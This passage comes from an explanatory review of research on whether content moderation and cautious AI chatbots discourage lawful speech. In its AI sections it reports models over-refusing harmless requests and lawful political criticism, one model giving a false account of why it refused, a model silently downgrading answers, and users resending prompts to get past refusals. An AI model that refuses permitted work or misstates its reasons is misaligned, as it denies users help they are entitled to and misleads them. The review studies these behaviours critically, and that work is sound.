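Das and Kramer avoided this problem by recording only whether someone had entered text. The text of abandoned drafts never left the user's computer. The Independent reported this safeguard, while the Star Tribune pointed out that the code in the user's browser can still read what they typed, so things people choose not to share "aren't entirely private".

Monitoring drafts raises a measurement problem as well as an ethical one. If people learn that a platform monitors the text box, they may type more carefully there or write their drafts in another program. A study of self-censorship could then cause some of the behaviour it was meant to measure.

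One compromise would be to analyse drafts on the user's own phone and add random noise to the result. Suppose the phone checks whether its owner abandoned a post that week which the filter would have allowed. Half of the time, at random, it reports the truth, and otherwise it reports yes or no with equal chance. If p is the true share of users who did so, the share of phones reporting yes is

0.5p + 0.25.

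If 35% of phones report yes, the overall rate is p = (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5 = 20%. The platform would learn this rate without being sure of any one person's answer, but the estimate would be less precise, as with a list experiment. The reports still wouldn't show why people abandoned their drafts, so researchers would have to compare rates under different filters.

### Do speech rules change content or only tone?

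The wording of published posts is easier to study than abandoned drafts because researchers don't have to collect private text. ThinkND's *Not the (Speech) Chilling Effect We Think*, an introduction to a podcast interview with Suneal Bedi, summarizes Bedi's 2021 article *The Myth of the Chilling Effect*. Bedi used text analysis to test how social media speech restrictions affect what people write, and concluded that they have little or no effect on a message's content and, at most, subtly alter its style or tone.

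That is evidence against the idea that any rule about speech makes people abandon their opinions. It also fits the Twitter trial, where many users kept the insult and changed a few letters. But calling the idea a "myth" goes too far, because comparing texts can miss several kinds of chilling effect.

Tone and content are hard to separate. Suppose someone wants to write that a council's decision was "stupid and corrupt" but, because of the rules, calls it "disappointing". Both versions criticize the council, so a program that counts topics would find no change, while one that counts emotional words would find a milder tone. Neither would necessarily detect that the writer had dropped an accusation of corruption. Tone also matters in American law. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court protected a man who wore a jacket with an obscenity about military conscription, partly because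 a politer phrase would not have conveyed the same feeling.

Comparing texts also leaves out people who wrote nothing, and their absence can look like a change in tone. Suppose eight people write posts with a toxicity score of 0.4 and two write posts with a score of 0.9, for an average of 0.5. If those two stop posting, the average falls to 0.4 even though nobody has changed their wording. Following the same people over time avoids this mistake, but it can only show changes in wording among those who keep writing.

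Finally, a small average change can hide a large change among a few people. With 200 texts per group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. If one writer in ten toned down their post by two standard deviations and the rest changed nothing, the average would shift by only 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers would probably find no effect, even though those writers might be the ones with the most to fear from the rule.

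### Turning five million tweets into points

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, compare the meanings of tweets using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Counting words is a cruder method, because people can express the same opinion in different words. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so each tweet is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a collection of tweets is a cloud of points.

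The researchers took 5 million political tweets by a representative sample of American users and scored each tweet for toxicity with Perspective, the classifier that the studies of Germany's law used. They then deleted every tweet above a chosen score and measured how far the cloud had changed, using a quantity called the Bhattacharyya distance:

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)], where Σ = (Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2.

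- μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the cloud before and after the deletion.
- Σ₁ and Σ₂ are covariance matrices, which describe how widely the points spread in each direction and how the directions vary together.
- The determinant, det, condenses each matrix into one number for the overall spread.
- The first term grows when the centre moves, and the second when the spread changes.

The paper prints the second term without the logarithm ln, but the distance between two identical clouds would then be 0.5 instead of 0.

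To follow the same calculation in one dimension, suppose that deleting toxic tweets moves the centre from 0 to 0.1 and reduces the variance from 1 to 0.8, so the average variance is 0.9. The first term is 0.1²/(8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.001, and the second is ½ ln(0.9/√0.8) ≈ 0.003. The distance is about 0.004, mostly from the narrower spread. For the real tweets, the change in spread accounted for about 96% of the distance. Habibi and colleagues conclude that removing toxic tweets mainly removes unusual ones.

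Deleting tweets with a toxicity score above 0.8 removed 3% of the sample. For comparison, the researchers sorted the tweets into 67 topics, such as taxes, vaccines and Syria, and deleted whole topics at random. They had to delete four topics, about 6% of the tweets, to change the cloud as much. Deleting toxic tweets removed the largest share from the topic of insults, but it also removed a lot from discussions of racism and Donald Trump. Deleting the same number of tweets at random had no effect on the distance.

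### How much has really been lost?

The filter reduced coverage of many subjects at once, but people could still read about all of them. The comparison with four topics therefore doesn't mean that four subjects disappeared.

The distance itself also seems too large. The text of the paper gives it as roughly 0.7, but the scales of its charts imply about 0.07. In theory, a Bhattacharyya distance is

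D = −ln(overlap),

where the overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. A distance of 0.07 would mean an overlap of about 0.93. But deleting 3% of a collection can't reduce its overlap with the original below √0.97 ≈ 0.985, even if the deleted tweets have nothing in common with the rest. That corresponds to a distance of 0.015, less than a quarter of the reported one.

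The impossible overlap probably arises because the formula assumes that the points follow a normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. The researchers tested 50,000 tweets and found no departure from this distribution, but the overlap suggests that the assumption fails in a way that affects the result. The result still usefully summarises changes in centre and spread, and the researchers applied the same formula to the deletion of topics. "Four topics" is therefore a rough comparison, not a measure of how many opinions a filter removes.

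More importantly for chilling effects, the study simulates removal and does not observe self-censorship. Users did not know about the imaginary filter, so they could not react to it, and Habibi and colleagues deliberately left out such reactions. Twitter had also already removed some tweets before the simulation, and only 432,882 of the 498,901 accounts in the original sample were still active when the researchers collected the data in early 2022. Anything users had held back was missing from the data both before and after the simulated deletion.

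Habibi and colleagues suggest the method could also measure how users react. Researchers could compare the clouds before and after a real rule change, with a comparison group to account for changes in the news. But because random deletion leaves the distance unchanged, the method can't detect a general drop in speech. If everyone posted half as often about the same things in the same way, the distance would be close to zero.

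The measure may also be weak at detecting softened posts. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite toxic tweets politely, much as Müller and Schwarz proposed for hateful posts. The average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, while the average similarity between the old and new versions was 0.97, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Tweets in general already had an average similarity of around 0.7, so 0.97 may overstate how much meaning was kept. One original tweet accused the Prophet Muhammad of several crimes. The rewritten version dropped the accusations and said only that people had described him in various ways, some of them controversial. If a nervous user made the same kind of edit, the two versions could score as nearly identical on a measure like this.

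### Unalive, seggs and river crabs

Some people change their wording but keep their meaning. TikTok users write "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" and "seggs" for "sex" because they believe the app will remove or hide videos containing the usual words. People often call this "algospeak", but the habit is older than TikTok. Chinese internet users have long used "river crab" to refer to censorship because it sounds similar in Chinese to the government's word "harmonious".

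Altered wording is a chilling effect when fear of a sanction causes it, even though the remark is still posted. As with shadowbanning, that fear may be mistaken. Altered wording can also keep people from finding what they need, as when a person searching for help with suicidal thoughts misses a video that avoids the word "suicide".

The Twitter trial gives a rare measurement of how often people disguise words in response to moderation software, because the researchers could see the text before and after editing, whereas outsiders normally see only the final version. Of 100 edits, 18 disguised a swear word, which implies that people did this after about 4% of all prompts.

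Coded words can badly distort keyword counts. Suppose people post 1,000 videos a day about suicide. After a platform tightens its filter, 550 videos use the word "suicide", 350 use "unalive" and 100 are never made. A researcher who counts only "suicide" would report a 45% fall, although the true fall is 10%. Adding "unalive" to the search fixes this only for a while. If the word becomes popular slang and appears in another 200 videos about computer games, the combined count rises to 1,100, and speech about suicide seems to have increased.

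Toxicity classifiers can make a similar mistake. If a classifier scores a disguised slur as milder than the original, a study will report that people became more polite. This may weaken the studies of Germany's law. Reading a sample of posts from before and after the change would show how common the problem is.

Researchers can look for coded words by examining the words around them. If "unalive" starts to appear next to the words that used to accompany "suicide", the two probably mean the same thing. This doesn't show why people switched, because they may be avoiding moderation or using slang they picked up from friends. Interviews can help identify motives, though someone who has used a word for years may not remember why they started.

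A stronger test would follow people who publish about the same subject on two sites with different rules. If someone writes "unalive" on TikTok and "suicide" on their own blog in the same week, the blog is a reasonable guide to what they would have written on TikTok without the filter. They may also be adjusting their wording for a different audience, so researchers should check whether they change other words that a filter is unlikely to flag.

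### Speech that moves elsewhere

People can also say the same thing somewhere else, which looks like silence in data from one site. Das and Kramer found that users who sent more private messages abandoned fewer comments, perhaps because they sent remarks meant for one person directly to that person. People can also switch accounts within a site. Hu and Barradas cite earlier research in which Reddit users used throwaway accounts to discuss divisive political events. Researchers who followed only their usual accounts would conclude that they had avoided the subject.

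Suppose someone writes 10 posts a month about abortion on a platform. After the platform tightens its rules, they write 7 there and 2 in a private group chat, and keep the last one to themselves. The platform's data show a 30% drop, but the person is saying only 10% less.

The larger figure, based on data from one site, overstates how much the speaker has been silenced, but it is close to the fall in how much other people hear. If 300 people see each public post and 15 see each message in the chat, the person's remarks used to be seen 3,000 times a month (10 × 300). They are now seen 2,130 times (7 × 300 + 2 × 15), a fall of 29%.

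Researchers could ask volunteers to share their activity from several services or to install software that counts what they post on each. The people who agree may not be typical, because someone who opened a second account to avoid attention has a reason to refuse. Surveys could at least ask whether a person said the same thing somewhere else, which would help to distinguish remarks that people took elsewhere from those they kept to themselves.

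## Do over-cautious AI models and filters silence their users?

A chatbot can prevent a remark from being drafted by refusing to help write it. Researchers call the refusal over-refusal if the request was harmless and permitted. To show that over-refusal silences people, they would have to measure how often a system wrongly refuses or blocks something, what users do next, and what users stop asking for. Most of the evidence covers only how often systems refuse.

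### Wrongful flags across nine identity groups

Companies often run a chatbot's answers through a separate filter before showing them to the user. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five services that can do this filtering. They used about 544,000 traditional moderation texts, such as tweets and online comments, and about 24,000 texts closer to what people write with AI, including summaries of films and television episodes. Human raters had already labelled the tweets and comments as acceptable or not. The researchers treated a film or television summary as acceptable if the film or show was rated suitable for young teenagers.

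They then sorted the texts by whether they concerned women, men, Christians, other religions, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people or disability. For each group, they calculated

suppression = (share of acceptable texts about the group that the service flags) / (share of all acceptable texts that it flags).

If a service flags 6% of all acceptable texts but 12% of those about disability, the ratio is 2. Google's service and Perspective return scores instead of flags, so the researchers compared median scores for those two. The table lists the worst-affected group for each service.

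| Service | Tweets and comments | Ratio | AI-related texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | Men | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people | 2.33 | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 |
| Anthropic's Claude, prompted to moderate | White people | 1.97 | Men | 2.96 |
| Google | Non-Christian religions | 1.20 | Non-Christian religions | 3.58 |
| Perspective | LGBT people | 1.58 | Men | 1.22 |

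A service with a high ratio doesn't necessarily block a lot of text. OpenAI's service flagged only 3% of acceptable AI-related texts, so its ratio of 5.05 implies that it flagged about 15% of those about men. Claude had a lower ratio for men but flagged 25% of acceptable texts about them. The paper also reports that Claude flagged 60% of acceptable tweets and comments, which at a ratio of 1.97 would mean flagging 118% of those about white people, so one of these two figures must be wrong or come from a different set of texts.

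The most consistent result, after allowing for text length and a few other features, was that all five services were harsher on acceptable texts about non-Christian religions. For the three services that return flags, the odds of a wrongful flag were roughly three to five times higher. Most services were also harsher on texts about the other groups, except Christians and straight people.

The services tended to make different mistakes for different groups. They were more likely to flag texts about disability as self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets and comments that Proebsting and colleagues read were political arguments. Of the 50 they sampled for OpenAI, 42 mentioned politics. Among the AI-related texts, violence was the most common theme. That may explain some of the high ratios for men, since films about men may contain more shootings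 and the analysis didn't adjust for violence.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), a later audit of five commercial services, found a similar problem. The services flagged too many posts that reclaimed a slur or argued against hate, and missed hateful posts that used coded language, probably because they relied heavily on words that name a group.

Both audits measure wrongful flags on texts that researchers chose. They don't show how often real users would encounter such flags, and a text about Muslims may not be by a Muslim writer. The audits also can't show how users react to a flag. A novelist whose scene disappears might rewrite it, switch to another tool or give up on the character.

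### Asking for a protest flyer

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether AI models will criticise governments. It comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and is funded through a trust that Meta contributes to. In March 2026 the Board's researchers sent seven requests, all in English, to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether a leader had done a good job. The last two asked the model to justify violence against the target or to satirise it.

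Each request named one of four targets, such as a leader or the government, in one of ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent every combination five times from an address in Australia, where such criticism is legal, and received 13,524 responses.

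Seven classifiers, one for each request, then labelled each response as a refusal or not. They agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. Refusals also included flyers that praised their target and opinions that gave both sides without answering yes or no.

| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
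| Violence, justified or satirised | 94% | 92% |

For flyers and limericks, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, after allowing for differences between models, places and targets. The 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the size of the difference is much less certain than its direction.

Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, while GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests for permissive places and 24% for restrictive ones. The average gap between permissive and restrictive places came from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 (16% against 59%), Gemini 3 Pro (1% against 30%) and Llama 4 Maverick (0% against 30%). One table in the report lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash on Taiwan, which seems to contradict its record of no refusals, but the table's figures fit the rest of the report if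 the names of several models are swapped.

Users of the companies' own chatbots may meet more refusals than this, because the researchers connected directly to the models, switched off the hosting companies' optional filters and told each model to follow instructions exactly. Lipphardt (2026) found that chatbots' web pages consistently moderate more strictly than direct connections do. Another limitation is that the researchers tested only in English. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models the same political questions in two languages. Claude Opus gave the answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese 88% of the time.

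Meta declined to comment on the Board's findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to Osmonbekov's questions. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, also reported that several AI companies did not immediately reply. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that the Board has no formal way to influence these companies' policies.

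The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way, but it suggests that they may have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies may have been wary of legal trouble. The models' own explanations are unreliable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it made none about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it made all five flyers about Donald Trump.

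### Why refusals are not the same as silence

*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) treats the Board's results as a censorship problem. Its title also suggests a chilling effect, but the results don't provide evidence of one, because researchers wrote all the requests and no user had the chance to be discouraged. A refused request is closer to a wrongful removal, because someone tried to say something and a system stopped them.

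The number of people affected depends on how often users make such requests. If one request in 100,000 is for a protest flyer, a 34% refusal rate for those flyers would block about one request in 290,000. Those users can write the flyer themselves or ask Grok 4 Fast. A refusal would do more harm to someone who can't easily write in the language they need, or whose employer provides only one chatbot.

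A user who stops asking a chatbot for flyers after it refuses five may just have learned that it won't make them, and may go on criticising the government as freely as before. This is a chilling effect only if they hold back because they fear a sanction, such as losing their account or being reported. A user who believed Claude Sonnet 4's false explanation about political figures might also stop requesting flyers about Trump, even though the model would have made them.

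A refusal rate can also fall because users hold back more. Suppose users send 1,000 harmless requests a month. The chatbot refuses 80 of the 200 that sound risky and 20 of the other 800, an overall rate of 10%. Users then learn to avoid risky-sounding subjects and send only 100 such requests, of which the chatbot refuses 40. The rate falls to 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. The company might conclude that its model has become less cautious, although the model hasn't changed and users are sending 100 fewer harmless requests.

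### Do fewer wrongful refusals mean more harmful answers?

Tests for over-refusal use harmless requests that look dangerous. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. Because the safe prompts are deliberately tricky, a model that refuses 10% of them probably refuses a much smaller share of everyday requests. The results are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often people encounter refusals.

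*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models on a similar test called OR-Bench. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% of harmful requests but refused 11% of harmless ones. In one case it refused to create a website because the content was "debatable". Across all the models, however, refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with answering harmful ones (r = −0.03). With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.46 and 0.41.

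The trade-off is easier to see within a single model. *OPIUM* (2026) adjusted the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to make it refuse more often. The paper then tested its own method, which aims to keep the model helpful on harmless requests.

| Version of the model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5% | 56.3% |
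| Adjusted to refuse more | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| Adjusted with OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% |

The simple adjustment prevented about 18 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests, but it also prevented about 18 full answers per 100 harmless ones. OPIUM did slightly better than the original on both measures, although each test had only about 320 prompts, so chance could explain much of the improvement. These results may be explained by differences in how well models recognise harm. Making a model more cautious leads it to refuse more harmless requests, but a model that recognises harm better can make fewer mistakes on both harmful and harmless requests.

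The over-refusal rate also depends on what researchers count as a refusal. With OPIUM, the model failed to answer 39% of the harmless requests in full, but it gave at least a partial, safe answer to 94% of them. The rate is therefore 39% if partial answers count as refusals and 6% if they don't.

These tests mostly involve small open models, older than those people now use. The Oversight Board's study covers more recent commercial models and also gives mixed evidence of a trade-off. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, which wrote every flyer and limerick, refused only 72% and 73% of the violent requests, while every other model refused at least 91%. But Gemini 3 Pro refused 96% of the violent requests and only 1% of the flyers and limericks about permissive places, so a model can evidently refuse violent requests without refusing much lawful criticism.

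### What people do after a refusal

Most experiments on refusals measure how people feel about them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively to a direct refusal and least negatively to a partial answer. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements. The user's intent explained only 0.04%, so people with harmless and harmful aims apparently judged refusals in much the same way.

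In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a chatbot's responses over 18 interactions. Depending on the group, the chatbot never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Participants preferred a wrong answer to a refusal, even though they recognised that wrong answers were less accurate than correct ones. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable when refusals were occasional, but didn't help when they were frequent.

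Those refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, so they implied that the chatbot lacked an answer, not that the user had asked for something forbidden. A safety refusal could be more discouraging because it can feel like an accusation. Nahar and colleagues also supplied the questions, so participants had no topics of their own to drop. The study measured satisfaction, but an annoyed user might argue with the chatbot instead of going quiet.

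People seeking help with their mental health have more at stake. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 people about what they expected before a refusal and how they coped afterwards, which a test of single answers would miss. But only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal when seeking support. Professionals rated refusals as slightly more helpful than users did (4.07 against 3.64), but in a sample this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

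Chat logs let researchers see what people do without asking them. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied 275,635 story requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found 24,291 cases in which people had sent edited versions of the same prompt. Many of these people were probably trying out different stories, but resending a prompt can also get past a refusal, because the same model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, made three of the five flyers that the Board's researchers requested about Japan's prime minister. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 84%.

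Counting repeated prompts misses users who gave up after a refusal, and those who carried on may have been more determined to begin with. A change of subject isn't clear evidence of discouragement either, because users often change the subject after ordinary answers too. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which also uses WildChat, new requests made up about 55% of follow-up messages and further attempts at the same request about 43%. To show that refusals discourage users, a study would have to find that new requests are more common after a refusal than after an ordinary answer.

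Researchers who look at one conversation at a time will miss most returns to an old request, and would mistake a user who tries again in a new chat for one who left. When Deshmukh and colleagues linked each story prompt to the earlier prompt it most resembled, 94% of the links were between different conversations.

WildChat's users are also an unusual group for studying caution. They received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations, so anyone nervous about being watched had good reason not to take part. Among the users' story prompts, 44% were explicit. The logs involve OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini, so they are a weak guide to how people react to newer models.

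Simulated users can't fill this gap. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a language model plays a user who responds to a refusal by explaining their harmless purpose, rephrasing the request or moving to a related topic. One simulated user who can't get help with persuasion techniques asks about "communication strategies" instead. This is a good way to test whether a chatbot recovers from a mistake, but the simulated user follows instructions, and a real person might close the window instead.

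### Measuring what people stop asking

None of these studies measures the requests that people never make. Gao, Chen and colleagues noted in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* that little was known even about how moderation works for users of AI products. A chatbot company could measure these unmade requests by studying its returning users before and after a change in its filter.

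Suppose a company tightens its chatbot's filter on questions about medicine doses, and the new filter wrongly refuses some harmless ones. Researchers follow people who were already using the chatbot and count their harmless questions about doses each week, along with their questions about cooking, which the change doesn't affect. Cooking questions fall by 2%, from 2,000 to 1,960, so questions about doses would presumably have fallen by 2% as well without the new filter.

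| Harmless questions about doses | Before | After | Expected without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions people asked | 500 | 430 | 490 |
| Questions the chatbot refused | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Questions it answered | 500 | 387 | 490 |
| Messages sent, including resends | 500 | 516 | 490 |

The chatbot gave 103 fewer answers than expected because it refused 43 questions and people never asked another 60. Counting only refusals would miss more than half of the loss. Counting messages would be worse. If people send each refused question three times, the total rises from 500 to 516, and interest in the subject seems to have grown. Researchers should therefore group repeated attempts into a single question, much as Deshmukh and colleagues grouped prompts for the same story.

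People who stop using the chatbot should stay in the study with a count of zero, or the study will miss the users who reacted most strongly. Raters should judge whether each question was harmless without knowing when the user asked it, and apply the same standard to both periods. Otherwise, a fall in dangerous questions could look like a chilling effect.

A third group of questions would help researchers tell whether users have become cautious or have just learned what the chatbot will answer. For example, the new filter might block questions about doses but not about side effects. If users stop asking about doses but keep asking about side effects, they may have learned that the chatbot won't answer questions about doses. If they also ask less about side effects, they have probably become wary of the whole subject. Researchers could then ask some of these users whether they feared a penalty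 and whether they found the information elsewhere.

The study would need roughly 8,700 users, a realistic number for a large chatbot. Suppose returning users ask an average of 0.5 questions about doses a month, and the change in each person's monthly count has a standard deviation of 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% fall, or 0.06 questions per person, researchers would need (2.8 × 2/0.06)² ≈ 8,700 users. This estimate ignores any uncertainty in the comparison topics. Deshmukh and colleagues could identify only 2,604 users in WildChat who had sent two similar story prompts.

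Companies don't always announce changes to their filters. Outsiders could detect some changes by sending the same set of requests every day, an extension of the repeated testing in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). These tests wouldn't show what users had stopped asking, so outsiders would also need the company's request counts or volunteers who share their chat histories.

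A change that users discover late would be especially useful to study. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a backlash over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which silently downgraded its answers to some requests. Anthropic partly cited national security and said the restrictions did not affect most coding and machine-learning work, so that work could serve as a comparison group. A study could compare how much people asked after the downgrades began with how much they asked after the downgrades became public. If affected users asked less only after the news came out, the likely reason would be that they had learned about the filter, rather than that they had been getting worse answers.

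## How large is the hidden cost once benefits are counted?

Harassment also silences people, so a filter that removes it can increase lawful speech as well as suppress it. *Empowering Speech by Moderating It* (Citron and Penney, 2024) cites a 2016 report in which 41% of women aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid online harassment, compared with 33% of men of the same age and 24% of internet users aged 30 and over. Some of those who censored themselves had presumably never been harassed, so harassment can make onlookers cautious, just as a filter can.

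Other people withdraw after being attacked. Danielle Citron, a law professor, interviewed more than 60 people whose intimate privacy someone had violated, for example by sharing nude images of them, and nearly all had become less willing to express themselves. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* provides some behavioural evidence, based on comments directed at the editors themselves. This association could exaggerate the effect, because editors may attract the most abuse during heated disputes, when they are unusually busy and about to slow down anyway.

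### A survey about a harassment law

In *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, Citron and Penney (2019) argue that a law against harassment can encourage speech by showing victims that the public wants them to stay online. The law might do this even if the authorities seldom enforced it. For instance, most people obey laws requiring them to clean up after their dogs, although hardly anyone enforces them, because the laws show what other people disapprove of.

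Penney asked American internet users to imagine a new law with tough civil and criminal penalties for posting content intended to harass or intimidate someone. Penney excluded responses that were incomplete, too fast or repeated, which left 1,212 of 1,296. The last column of the table is 100% minus the published figure.

| Activity | No impact or more likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Spending time online | 87% | 13% |
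| Sharing content they made | 67% | 33% |
| Speaking or writing about certain topics | 62% | 38% |
| Contributing to social networks | 56% | 44% |

Citron and Penney conclude there was little evidence of a substantial chilling effect, but the last column appears to show one. The middle column combines people who would speak more with people the law wouldn't affect, so its 62% could include 40% who would speak more, or only 2%.

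These are almost certainly the same answers that Penney had published two years earlier as evidence of chilling effects. Both articles report the same number of respondents, although they date the survey a year apart. The percentages who said they would speak less or share less match to within a point, and both articles report that 69% would be more careful. The 2019 article therefore reinterprets the first survey rather than providing independent evidence against it.

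Later summaries overstate the result. The 2024 essay says that 87% of participants would speak and write online as much as before or more, but in the 2019 article that figure refers to time spent online. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement*, a brief on Canada's planned legislation, uses the survey to argue that any chilling effect is negligible.

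The better evidence for a benefit is the difference between women and men. After allowing for age, income, privacy concerns and other factors, women's answers were more favourable than men's by 0.15 points for spending time online, 0.12 for sharing and 0.15 for contributing to social networks, presumably on a five-point scale. The gap for speaking about certain topics was 0.07 and could easily be due to chance. But these gaps don't show that women would say more than they do now. If men's sharing score fell by 0.30 points and women's by 0.18, the gap would be 0.12 even though both groups expected to share less.

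A criminal law is also a poor proxy for a filter. Citron and Penney have since worked with the media researcher Alexis Shore Ingber on protections against intimate-privacy violations, including protections that platforms provide. In *The Expressive Power of Protecting Intimate Privacy* (Citron, Penney and Shore Ingber, 2025), they acknowledge that claims about the benefits of such protections had lacked proof. *Platforms, Privacy, and Power* (Shore Ingber, Citron and Penney, 2025) found that people were more willing to express themselves sexually in public online spaces if the platform, rather than the government, was responsible for the privacy policy. That finding doesn't show how either arrangement compares with having no policy.

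If people do speak more because they know someone will protect them, that benefit depends on publicity. Onlookers' caution does too, because they have to know about a filter to fear it. An announcement meant to reassure people who have faced abuse could therefore make other users more wary.

### Do the targets of abuse come back?

The best field evidence comes from Jiménez-Durán, who reported a random half of 6,148 hateful tweets to Twitter in 2020. About 98% of the tweets contained a slur about disability, and most were replies to another user. Over the next three weeks, people spent an estimated 10% more time tweeting and liking if Jiménez-Durán had reported the reply they received. Among replies that human annotators classified as attacks, the increase was 13.4%, or 0.65 hours (p = 0.008).

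Such a large effect from the reports is hard to explain. They raised the share of tweets that Twitter removed by only 1.4 percentage points, from 2.1% to 3.5%. If removals explained the whole effect on people under attack, each extra removal would have led to about 46 more hours of activity in three weeks (0.65/0.014). Twitter also imposed penalties that outsiders couldn't see, such as locking an account, and it sent Jiménez-Durán updates on about one report in eight. Even if each of those updates reflected an extra penalty, the people attacked in those cases would have had to roughly double their activity to account for the effect.

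One possible explanation is that some of these people had reported the tweet themselves and then heard from Twitter that it had acted. If so, learning that someone was on their side may have mattered more than the removal. *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings* (Ferrali and Larreguy, 2024) provides some support for this idea. It analyses a trial in which an organisation in an unnamed authoritarian country reported harassing posts to Twitter and sent supportive messages to the activists being attacked. Twitter replied that the posts were not harassment, and the harassers carried on as before.

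Activists who received a private message became slightly more active (by 0.09 standard deviations, p = 0.11), while those who received public support became slightly less active (by 0.06, p = 0.12). Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Ferrali and Larreguy think public support made activists and their followers afraid of retaliation. The activists' government had jailed people for their posts, so the result may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests support can backfire if it draws attention to the person it is meant to help.

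Removing abuse doesn't always increase activity. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and concluded that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement. The Nextdoor trials detected no change in participation. But these studies mostly followed ordinary readers, so a benefit to the few people under attack might not show up in the average.

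### Adding up the gains and losses

Suppose a million people each write 10 lawful posts a month on a platform. Its filter wrongly removes 10,000 posts by 10,000 different authors, who then write 10% less and so withhold another 10,000 posts. The other 990,000 people become slightly more cautious and write 0.5% less, which costs 49,500 posts. The total loss is

10,000 + 10,000 + 49,500 = 69,500 posts.

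The moderation log shows only the first 10,000 lost posts, about one in seven. But suppose the filter also removes enough abuse for 10,000 people who had left the platform to return, and each of them writes 5 posts a month. They add 50,000 posts, so the net loss is 19,500.

The 10% fall among moderated authors has some basis in evidence. Facebook users posted about 35% less in the week after a deletion and then seem to have returned to their usual rate, which works out at about 9% of a month's posts. The 0.5% fall among everyone else is a guess, and changing it can reverse the result:

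| Fall in onlookers' posting | Posts onlookers withhold | Total loss | Net result after 50,000 returning posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20,000 | Gain of 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 29,900 | Gain of 20,100 |
| 0.3% | 29,700 | 49,700 | Gain of 300 |
| 0.5% | 49,500 | 69,500 | Loss of 19,500 |
| 1% | 99,000 | 119,000 | Loss of 69,000 |

The platform's gains and losses cancel out when onlookers each write about 0.3% less, or one fewer post every 33 months. The log would contain 10,000 wrongful removals in every row of the table, so a platform could not use it to tell which row applied.

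A change this small is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the change in each person's monthly posts has a standard deviation of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.03 posts, researchers would need about

(2.8 × 10/0.03)² ≈ 870,000 users,

which is most of the platform. They would also need a similarly large comparison group that the filter didn't affect, and they would have to rule out every other cause of a 0.3% change. Onlookers might even post more if the filter reassures them, as some of the Reddit studies suggest.

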